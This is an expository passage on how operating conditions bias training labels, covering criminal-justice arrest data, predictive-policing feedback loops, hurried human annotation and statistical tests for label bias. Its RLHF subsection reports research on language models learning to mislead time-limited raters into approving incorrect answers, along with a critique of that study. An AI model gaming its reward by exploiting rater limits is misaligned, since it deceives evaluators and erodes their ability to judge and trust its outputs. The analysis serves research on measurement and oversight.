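Demand is most likely to be underestimated in areas that start with little supply. In the Copenhagen simulation, demand was capped in 61% of hours in one western part of the city, which had only two charging stations, and in 3% of hours in an area just west of the centre. Estimates based only on completed charging sessions would therefore be much further below actual demand in the first area. Hüttel and colleagues caution that this area is mainly residential and that home charging, which they left out, could meet most of its demand.

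The most direct way to break the cycle is to increase supply for a while and see how much people use. If the station had 15 bicycles for a week, its records would show all the demand. Hüttel and colleagues suggest that mobile charging stations could do this for electric cars.

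## Arrests as a label for offending

Before a trial, an American judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant. Many courts give the judge a *risk assessment*, a score based on facts such as age and criminal record. The score is meant to estimate the chance that the person will commit another offence. Nobody can observe every offence, so developers train and test the scores on whether the police arrest the person again within some period. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that many crimes are never recorded, and that differences in police resources can widen the gap between recorded and actual crime.

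In the best-known dispute about these scores, both sides accepted re-arrest as the label for reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool used in Broward County, Florida, produced more false alarms for Black defendants than for White ones. Critics replied that the scores were well calibrated for both groups. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) object that much of the later research equates re-arrest with reoffending.

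### Arrests that change when behaviour does not

Arrests can fall without any sign that people are committing fewer offences. In *Do Police Make Too Many Arrests?*, Cho, Gonçalves and Weisburst (2021) studied what happened in more than 1,500 American municipalities after an officer was killed on duty. The officer's colleagues made about 10% fewer arrests for one to two months. Reported crime did not change significantly, and neither did the number of emergency calls in the 56 police departments that supplied call records. The calls matter because the public decides whether to make them, while officers influence which crimes are recorded. The study is less informative about offences such as drug possession, which rarely have a victim who would call.

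Arrests also depend on where officers spend their time. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, used phone locations to follow 9,557 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 2.7% more time in a neighbourhood for every additional 10 percentage points in its share of Black residents. In the six cities with public arrest data, officers' time accounted for about 55% of the gap in arrests between Black and White neighbourhoods, after allowing for other neighbourhood characteristics. Differences in arrests per hour of officers' time accounted for the rest. The researchers controlled for income, population density and homicides, but officers may still have been responding to crimes that these measures missed.

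Speeding allows a better test, because devices can record it whether or not an officer is watching. In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) compared nearly 800,000 speeding stops in ten American cities with telematics data (records of vehicles' locations and speeds) from about 25 million trips. The share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h over the limit in an area was almost unrelated to the share of its residents who were not White (correlation 0.04). But areas with 10% of a city's population had 56% to 76% of its speeding stops.

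The direction of the disparity varied by city. The researchers' model implies that, for the same driving, an area of Mesa, Arizona, where 75% of residents are not White gets almost three times as many speeding stops as an area where 25% are not White. In Houston, the area with more non-White residents gets a little over half as many stops as the other. On average across the ten cities, it gets about 20% more. Areas with more speeding got more stops, so the stops contain some information about behaviour, but a model trained on them would also learn where each city's police prefer to enforce the limit. One weakness of the study is that people who share their driving data may not drive like everyone else.

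Officers' decisions can affect the label even when drivers behave the same way. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) followed 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than White drivers travelling at the same speed.

### Arrests for violent offences

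Developers can use arrests for violent crimes instead of arrests for any offence. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes this as choosing scarcer but more meaningful data. Police have less discretion over arrests for violence than over arrests for minor offences. The racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes also roughly matches what victims report in surveys.

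Fogliato and colleagues tested this label on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The table shows how often the police made an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
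| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Black offenders were less likely to be arrested, contrary to what research on drug and traffic offences would suggest. Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults in Memphis led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the state's rate for Black offenders.

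Suppose a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault next year that comes to the attention of the police. At these rates, the man in Memphis has about a 10% chance of being arrested for it, and the man in Nashville about 22%. A model trained to predict arrests that can tell the cities apart would rate the man in Nashville as about twice as dangerous. Similarly, Fogliato and colleagues warn that a model could underestimate the risk that sex offenders will reoffend, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

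These data do not show why arrest rates differ between places. The number of officers per incident was unrelated to the share of offenders who were Black, so a staff shortage is not an obvious explanation. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some police forces may not submit incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. The data also omit crimes that the police never heard about. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

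### Two people with the same arrest record

Location helps to predict arrests, but including it can make predictions of offending worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this by comparing two people with the same arrest record who live in differently policed areas.

Alan lives in a heavily patrolled area, where half of all offences lead to an arrest. Brian lives in a lightly patrolled area, where a fifth do. People in both areas commit six offences a year on average. Each person's expected number of offences next year is halfway between that average and the number they committed last year.

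| | Alan | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Alan and Brian have the same arrest record, but Alan committed fewer offences because the police catch more people in his area. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and area gives Alan the higher score because he is more likely to be arrested again, even though Brian will offend more. A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score, which still understates Brian's risk of offending relative to Alan's, but by less.

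If a model had data on what the men had done, their area would add little to its predictions of future offending. The area is informative because the model has data only on their arrests, which depend on both their behaviour and the policing. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a *collider*. Among people with the same value of a collider, a stronger contribution from one cause implies a weaker contribution from the other.

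### The feature-exclusion theorem

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result about when to leave a feature out. As before, let N be the target and Y the proxy label, both with finite variance. Let X be the features that both models use, and Z the extra feature or features. The two models are:

Fuller model: F = E[Y | X, Z]

Simpler model: S = E[Y | X]

Each predicts the proxy label as well as its features allow. The theorem gives the difference between their mean squared errors when the quantity of interest is the target:

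E[(F − N)²] − E[(S − N)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(F, N | X)]

The first two terms on the right together equal the fuller model's gain in accuracy on the proxy label, which is never negative. The last term contains the covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the target among cases with the same X. If this covariance is zero or negative on average, the fuller model cannot predict the target better than the simpler one, and it does worse if the two models' predictions differ.

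To prove this, let D = F − S, which is the adjustment that the extra feature makes to the prediction. Expanding the squares gives

(F − N)² − (S − N)² = D² + 2DS − 2DN

We now average over cases with the same X. Among these cases, the simpler prediction S is constant and equals the average of the fuller predictions, so D and 2DS both average zero. Because D averages zero, the average of DN is the covariance of D and N, which equals Cov(F, N | X). The average of D² is the variance of F among cases with the same X. By the law of total variance, averaging this over all X gives E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)], which completes the proof.

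A corollary gives a simpler rule for a single extra feature Z when the fuller model has the form F = h(X) + cZ, where h is any function and c is a constant. The rule depends on how Z correlates with the proxy label and with the target among cases with the same X. If the two correlations have opposite signs on average, or the correlation with the target is zero, leaving Z out improves predictions of the target (unless c is zero, in which case the models are identical). The developer can calculate the correlation with the proxy label but not the one with the target, because the data do not contain the target.

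Including the feature can make the model worse even when both correlations are positive. Let b be the average covariance of Z with the target among cases with the same X, divided by the average variance of Z among those cases. Then b is the best adjustment per unit of Z for predicting the target, while c is the best adjustment for predicting the proxy label. The difference in the theorem equals c(c − 2b) times that average variance. If c is positive, the fuller model is worse whenever b is less than half of c, so the neighbourhood is worth including only if its relationship with offending is more than half as strong as its relationship with arrests.

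Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyse a model in which policing and behaviour both affect arrests, and behaviour partly persists over time. They set the strength of each of these links to 0.4. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, then among people with the same past arrests, its covariance with future arrests is 0.31 and its covariance with future offending is −0.064. The covariance with future offending becomes positive once the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour exceeds about 0.09, but by the calculation above, the simpler model remains better until that effect reaches about 0.38.

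### Felony cases and hospital patients

The researchers applied the theorem's lesson to 25,918 felony cases from a large American county from 2013 to 2019. Their fuller model predicted re-arrest from age, the number of past arrests and whether the latest arrest was in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. The simpler model left out the district.

The arrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the offending. They assumed that each person's chance of offending again was

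logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

Here logit⁻¹ converts a number into a probability, Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ (rho) is the assumed relationship between the district and offending. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance of offending is about 43% outside a heavily policed district. The chance inside one is about 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5.

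The simpler model had the higher AUROC for simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the fuller model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The re-arrest data are the same in every version, so they cannot be used to determine which value of ρ is right. Alan and Brian's case suggests a negative value if the two kinds of district have similar rates of offending. But a district might have many arrests because it has a lot of crime, in which case ρ could be positive. The exercise shows how much the choice of features depends on the assumed value of ρ, but it does not establish that courts should leave location out.

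The second application used health records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released from their study of spending as a label for medical need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical costs. The fuller model used 150 features covering patients' current health, past costs and demographics, while the simpler one used only the 128 features about current health. They counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

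The simpler model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size the researchers tried, and it also selected more Black patients. This is stronger evidence than the felony example because the researchers did not choose the relationship between the features and need. However, to protect patients' privacy, the released data were synthetic records that approximately reproduced the statistical patterns in the originals, so the size of the improvement might differ for real patients. The researchers also removed past costs and demographics together, so the comparison does not show which of them made the fuller model perform worse.

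### When more information does help

Many researchers advise developers to use every available feature, on the grounds that a useful feature improves the predictions and an algorithm with enough data will learn to ignore a useless one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite work by Richard Berk and Charles Manski as examples of this view. This reasoning is correct for predictions of the label itself.

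It is also correct for the target if the proxy label is the target plus noise independent of all the features. The extra feature then has the same relationship with the label as with the target. In the linear case b equals c, so c(c − 2b) becomes −c², and the fuller model is better unless the feature makes no difference. The noise can have a nonzero average, because a constant error affects both models equally.

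Including the neighbourhood would also reduce the error if police everywhere made arrests for the same fraction of offences, because the label would be too low but c would be smaller than b. This assumption is hard to defend for assault, given the evidence from Memphis and Nashville, and for traffic offences, given the speeding data.

Most risk assessments use past arrests, which still reflect policing if the neighbourhood is left out. Other features, such as the court that heard an earlier case, could also reveal where a person lives. Another option is to train with the neighbourhood and then set it to the same value for everyone when predicting, as with the number of free beds in intensive care.

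### How patrols produce the next round of labels

Police forces also use crime records to decide where to patrol. The patrols discover crimes, which enter the records and influence where officers go next. With predictive policing, frequent patrols can therefore keep recorded crime high, much as low supply kept recorded demand low at the bicycle station.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse this with an urn model. The urn contains balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day, a police force draws a ball, puts it back and sends its only patrol to the matching area. If the patrol discovers a crime there, the force adds another ball of that colour.

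Suppose a police force chooses which of two areas to patrol with probability proportional to the crimes recorded in each, and an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to the first area and an 11% chance in the second. In the long run, the share of patrols that go to the second area approaches 100%, because each visit there is slightly more likely to add a recorded crime, which leads to more visits and more recorded crimes. If the chances are equal, the split settles at a random value influenced by the starting counts, so the force never learns that the areas are alike.

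Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records no matter where the patrol goes. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and both reflect the true rates, the first area ends up with 46.4% of patrols, close to its 47.6% share of crime. The error is larger when the areas' crime rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 30%, the first area gets 17.7% of patrols although it has 25% of the crime.

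Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some of the crimes that patrols discover out of the records. If patrols go to one area 90% of the time, the force leaves out 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. The remaining records then reflect the areas' relative crime rates. They simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods, one of which had an estimated 56.7% of the pair's combined drug use, based on health surveys. The urn model eventually sent every patrol to that neighbourhood, but with the correction its share of patrols settled near 56.7%. The correction assumes that patrols discover crime at the true rate, so it may fail if officers overlook more offences in one area than in the other.

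The loop does not always favour the same neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so three officers would detect 87.5% of crimes. The study compared the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system, with simpler methods that send officers to places with many past crimes.

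Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some settings, the loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods. The simulation treated recorded crimes as the only crimes in the city, so it could not reveal neighbourhoods whose crimes had always gone unrecorded.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles, in which an algorithm chose patrol locations on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The trial found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two kinds of day. This is evidence that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts in the short run, but the trial did not examine how repeated use would change the records.

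## Human annotations made under time and staffing limits

Spending, admissions and arrests are by-products of running a service. Developers can instead pay people, called annotators or raters, to label cases specifically for training a model. An annotator might decide whether an X-ray shows arthritis, or which of two chatbot answers is better. These labels are usually closer to the target than a hospital's bills are, but annotators also work under operating constraints. The label an item receives can depend on how many minutes they get per item, what they earn, what the guidelines say, whether they need to know the subject, and whether software suggests an answer first.

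### Annotation as measurement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that survey researchers use for people's answers to questions. They write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

- μⱼ is the true label.
- βⱼ is error that comes from the item, such as a blurred image that misleads everyone.
- ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as strictness or a lack of expertise.
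- σᵢⱼₜ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness or distraction.

For yes-or-no labels, the sum determines the probability of a correct label. For matters of judgement, such as whether a remark is offensive, the framework adds a term δᵢⱼ for the annotator's settled view of the item.

Suppose five annotators each label the same hundred sentences twice. The term ρ describes an annotator's tendency to make more mistakes across all the sentences, and σ describes how much an annotator's labels for the same sentence vary between the two rounds. Sentences that most annotators get wrong have a large β. Separating these effects requires annotators to share items. If one person labels all the medical sentences and another labels all the legal ones, more mistakes on the medical sentences could mean either that those sentences are harder or that the first annotator is worse.

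Repeated labels cannot separate μ from β, because both stay the same no matter who labels the item or how often. If a time limit makes every annotator miss the same mistake, their labels will agree and the wrong label will look correct.

Chew and colleagues applied the framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained why. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense. The researchers treated the label with the most approvals as correct. They estimated that a typical annotator got a typical item wrong about 18% of the time. The estimate rises to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, and to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average.

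When the standard was instead each annotator's later view of their own work, the results varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. The annotators also differed in how strictly they judged each other. A typical judge approved about 90% of labels, but one a standard deviation stricter would approve about 76%. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences in interpretation. That is plausible, although four people are very few for estimating how much annotators vary.

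They also report variation between occasions, but their two "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same label, so this result is not evidence about tiredness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did repeat the task. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater who picks her usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also agree with herself 68% of the time. As for tiredness within a session, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found almost identical patterns of judgement in the first, middle and last third of each judge's work.

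### When software suggests the label first

To save time, many projects show annotators a label from an AI system and ask them to correct it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. A random half of the annotators had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it.

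Annotators who had to type rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%, with no significant difference after adjustment). This small change to the interface altered the labels although the tables were the same. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no clear difference, perhaps because it was so small. People with a favourable view of AI missed more mistakes.

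Software suggestions can do more lasting harm than annotator tiredness because they depend on the item being labeled. In the additive formula, the error is b·E[C | X], and if C is the software's suggestion, the features may predict it almost perfectly. A model trained on the same images can therefore learn the software's mistakes wherever annotators accepted them. Errors from tiredness mostly average out, unless some feature predicts when the annotator was tired.

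*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) examined whether AI assistance makes labels more accurate. Because radiologists are scarce and expensive, some projects use annotators without medical training. In this study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The assistant was trained on other X-rays from the same public repository, and the researchers chose the 50 images so that it agreed with the repository's labels on 35 of them.

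They scored the students against the repository's labels and against the grades of a separate panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists. The panel did not see the repository's labels or the assistant's answers. It graded 23 of the 50 knees as doubtful, between healthy and arthritic, and the main analysis excluded these knees.

| Standard | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
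|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 (1.08 to 1.40) |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |

The gain fell from 4.9 percentage points to 2.4 and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from leaving out the 23 doubtful knees, since the gain on the other 27 was also small and uncertain when measured against the repository's labels. On the doubtful knees, seeing the assistant's answer led students to switch to the repository's label 116 times and away from it 26 times, so they had mainly learned how the repository classifies borderline cases.

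The panel's grades are not necessarily closer to the truth. Its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their grades were higher on average than the repository's.

Baltay and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted labels. But a model trained on them would probably learn some of the repository's labeling tendencies on borderline knees, and this would look like an improvement when the model was tested against the repository's labels. The students gave a first diagnosis before they saw the assistant's, and these first answers were about as accurate as those in the session without AI. A developer who asks for both answers can keep an unassisted label for every item with little extra effort.

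### Ratings used to train language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the target is correctness, the rating is a proxy label.

Raters may have little time or expertise. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that people who rated Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had three minutes per answer. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, contractors who rated Bard's successor, Gemini, could at first skip questions outside their expertise, but new guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note.

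Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct, regardless of length, and 95% of both correct and incorrect answers look correct on a quick reading. A short answer takes two minutes to check and a long one takes eight. A rater with three minutes per answer can check the short ones, so she approves 70% of them. She cannot finish checking the long ones, so she goes by how they look and approves 95%. With ten minutes per answer, she would have approved 70% of each. A reward model trained on her ratings scores long answers higher, and a language model trained with that reward model writes longer answers.

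The time limit is the same for every answer, but it only affects those that take longer to check. Since these answers can be identified by their length, the rating is a confounded proxy label.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge answers under time limits. Some raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Other raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers took the correct answers for the passages from people without a time limit, and those for the programs from a full set of tests.

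Before RLHF, the raters were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time on the questions and 31% of the time on the programs. Guessing on the questions would be wrong half the time. The table shows how often the raters approved incorrect answers or programs before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
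| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut most passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passages. When they repeated the second set-up with full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They did not repeat the human ratings.

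The flawed set-up resembles an extreme time limit because a reward model without access to the passage can only reward arguments for sounding right. This flaw does not affect the raters' error rates before RLHF. Those rates show that people often misjudged these answers within three minutes, but everyone had the same limit, so it is unclear how much a longer one would have helped.

Short reviews can also let errors into the tests that developers use to compare models. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, were told to spend at most five minutes checking the reasoning behind each answer. According to Ríos (2025), the research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, later put the error rate at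 18%. The way questions were selected also contributed to the errors, because the exam accepted only questions that leading models had got wrong, and a model is especially likely to be marked wrong when the official answer is incorrect.

### Majority voting

A common response to unreliable raters is to have several people label each item and take the majority's answer. This works well when the raters' mistakes are unrelated to each other. If each of five such raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

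Majority voting can make shared mistakes worse. Suppose a long answer is wrong but convincing, and each hurried rater has a 65% chance of approving it. A majority of five raters will approve it 76% of the time, and a majority of 25 will approve it 94% of the time. In Chew's framework, voting reduces the effects of ρ and σ but leaves β unchanged.

In Beck's experiment, only 31% of annotators noticed a wrong figure when this required understanding the reporting rules, and only 21% recognised a correct figure in another table as correct. A majority vote would have produced the wrong label in both cases. The cause was probably a lack of knowledge more than a lack of time, but voting fails in either case if most annotators are wrong. Agreement between annotators is also a weak safeguard. Beck and colleagues warn that it may overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

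### Remedies and their cost

The easiest remedy is to store the working conditions with each label: the time allowed and used, the pay, the version of the guidelines, any suggestion shown to the rater, and the rater's expertise. Annotation software can log most of this automatically.

The time a rater spends is hard to interpret by itself. In *DynaPix* (2026), people predicting what would happen next in a video took a median of 39.9 seconds on one type of question and 15.8 on another, but were less accurate on the slower type because it was harder. *AgentHop* (2026) found no systematic link between how fast its auditors worked and how severe their verdicts were. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared the same 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Leaving out a fast professional reader changed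 the results about as much as leaving out much slower annotators. Deleting every quick label could therefore remove good raters' work and easy items.

Assigning items to raters at random makes rating conditions easier to compare. If a company sends its long medical questions to a hurried team and its short ones to a careful team, it can't separate the effect of the team from the effect of the questions. With random assignment, both teams get similar questions on average, and the features no longer predict which team gave the rating. However, some questions then go to people who know less about the subject. Randomising only among qualified raters avoids this, but requires more qualified raters.

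A company can also randomise the time limit, since random assignment does not remove a pressure that all raters share. In the invented example, it could give raters ten minutes instead of three for a random tenth of the answers. Approval of long answers would fall from 95% to 70% in that tenth, which would reveal the problem even if nobody knew which answers were correct. If half of the answers were long and raters used only the time they needed, up to the limit, the extra checking would add about 10% to total working time.

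A slower second reading of a random sample also shows which labels are wrong. The second reader should not see the first label or any suggestion from software. If the first reading takes three minutes for each of 10,000 answers, it takes 500 hours in total. Rereading 500 randomly chosen answers for 15 minutes each would add 125 hours, compared with 2,500 for rereading all of them. If the second reader disagreed with 20% of the sampled labels, the disagreement rate for the whole set would probably be within 3.5 percentage points of 20%. The second reader's labels can then serve as a reference for correcting the rest, provided the slower readers are reliable. Baltay's panel worked without suggestions and still disagreed about many of the knees, so a developer should have at least two people read some of the sample independently.

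## Tests for whether a label tracks operations

Before correcting a label, a developer needs to know whether operating conditions affect it. The records alone cannot settle this, because label bias is a mismatch with a target that the records do not contain. Li and colleagues call a label biased if, for some group g,

P(Y = N | G = g) ≠ P(Y = N | G ≠ g)

Y is the recorded label, N is the target, and G is the group, which could be a hospital, shift, race or sex. Calculating either side requires N.

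Recording the operational factor does not solve the problem. In the additive case, a perfect model that receives both the features X and the factor C predicts

E[Y | X, C] = E[N | X, C] + bC

Like the landlord's timesheets, the records are equally consistent with a difference in need and an effect of staffing. A model that predicts the label accurately may still be biased.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports an experiment in which researchers flipped labels at increasing rates. One of their measures of bias, which they calculated without an unbiased test set, rose with the rate of flipping. The researchers knew the original labels, but a developer sees only one value of the measure, which a real difference between groups could also produce. A useful test therefore has to add something to the records, such as an assumption, a second outcome or a few reference labels.

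### Operational variables in the logs

The easiest test uses logs of when and where each case arose, who handled it and how busy the service was. The developer predicts the label from facts about the cases, then checks whether adding occupancy, shift, site or staff identity improves the prediction. Estimating how much the label differs across operating conditions for similar cases is better than comparing AUROCs, which barely change with effects of this kind. The developer can also shuffle the operational variable among similar cases many times. If the real values predict the label better than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

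A positive result may still reflect real differences in need. Suppose a hospital admits 36% of chest-pain patients who arrive at night and 28% of patients with the same recorded features who arrive by day. The night doctors may be less experienced and more cautious, but people with mild pain may also wait until morning, which would make the night patients sicker.

The two explanations are easy to confuse in hospital laboratory data. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff usually collect blood and urine in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. Tests at other hours are more often for patients who worry the staff, so the time at which a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first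 attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent testing of sicker patients.

The test is more informative when the operational variable has little to do with need. Which psychiatrist is on call may be such a variable. Moss, Nauranga and colleagues (2018), in *Variation in admission rates between psychiatrists on call*, examined 1,530 emergency cases and found no differences in characteristics between the patients whom different psychiatrists reviewed. When the patients are similar, a gap in admission rates suggests a difference between the psychiatrists. Studies cited in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* found that emergency physicians at the same hospital admit Medicare patients at different rates, but this finding is harder to interpret without knowing how the hospital assigned the patients.

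Researchers have used free intensive-care beds as an instrument for the same reason. A sudden change in the service can also help. If the hospital puts a senior doctor on the night shift and the night admission rate falls from 36% to 29% within a week, staffing explains the drop much better than a change in the patients does.

A negative result applies only to logged factors that varied in the data. If every hospital in a dataset is always short of beds, bed supply will not predict the label, even though it affects every case. The timing test for sepsis models also needs only logs, but it detects predictions made after staff already suspected sepsis, not the effects of staffing or capacity.

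### Calibration on several proxies

Another check uses a second outcome. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) compares a model's calibration across groups for each of several proxies. If people in two groups with the same score have the same average outcome, the model meets a condition called *sufficiency* for that outcome.

A proxy that results from the target is unbiased if, among people with the same value of the target, the proxy does not depend on the group. If a model fails sufficiency on an unbiased proxy, it also fails on the target. Without further assumptions, passing on the proxy does not show that the model passes on the target, because noise in the proxy can hide a gap. In a simulation with a known target, a model trained on a biased proxy looked fair on that proxy but not on the target or on two unbiased proxies. The gap was smaller on the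 noisier of the two unbiased proxies.

They then used the synthetic version of Obermeyer's hospital data, with 48,784 patient-years, to train a model on spending without race. As in the original study, the model gave Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients. At the same score, White patients also had somewhat higher spending. A developer might add race to the model to remove that difference. Doing so made spending equal at the 55th percentile, where doctors began to consider patients for the programme, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions, which are a closer measure of need than spending.

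The same comparison could test for an operational factor if the groups were hospitals, or busy and quiet hours. Suppose a model predicts transfer to intensive care, and two hospitals, one with many beds and one with few, each transfer 20% of patients with a certain score. If 6% of patients with that score die at the first hospital and 10% at the second, the score may indicate more severe illness where beds are scarce. Worse care at the second hospital could also explain the difference, so a third measure that treatment affects less, such as blood results on arrival, would help distinguish the two explanations.

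The method needs at least one proxy that is free of the bias, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to identify a biased proxy without one. They treat chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy, although a condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can use several imperfect proxies to work out each one's error rates without observing the true label. This requires the proxies' errors to be independent among cases with the same true label and the same observed characteristics. Three annotators who make unrelated mistakes might meet that condition, but intensive-care transfer, organ support and length of stay probably would not, because a full unit can affect all three.

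### A falsification test

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for cases where a developer can name an outcome that a model should not be predicting. In psychology, a measure has *discriminant validity* if it avoids capturing something else, as when a depression questionnaire does not mainly measure anxiety. For the test, the developer chooses one or more *permissible* outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the target, and one *impermissible* outcome, all of them yes-or-no.

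With one permissible outcome, the test has four steps:

1. Set some cases aside and use them to calibrate the model's scores to each outcome separately. This means fitting a logistic regression that converts a score into a probability of that outcome, a method called Platt scaling.
2. For each remaining case, calculate the loss on each outcome. One choice is log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened.
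3. Subtract the loss on the permissible outcome from the loss on the impermissible one.
4. Use a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes account of both the signs and the relative sizes of the differences, to check whether they tend to be positive.

If the differences are significantly positive, the model predicts the permissible outcome better and passes the test. Any other result is inconclusive, because there may be too few cases to detect a difference.

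When there are several permissible outcomes, the developer ranks the losses within each case and averages the impermissible outcome's rank across cases. Shuffling the losses within each case many times shows what average rank to expect by chance. Testing several models or impermissible outcomes requires stricter thresholds, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

Coston first applied the test to data on law-school applicants. The model, a logistic regression, used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether applicants' first-year law-school grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender. Of the four outcomes, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7% of applicants and the best predicted for 2.4%.

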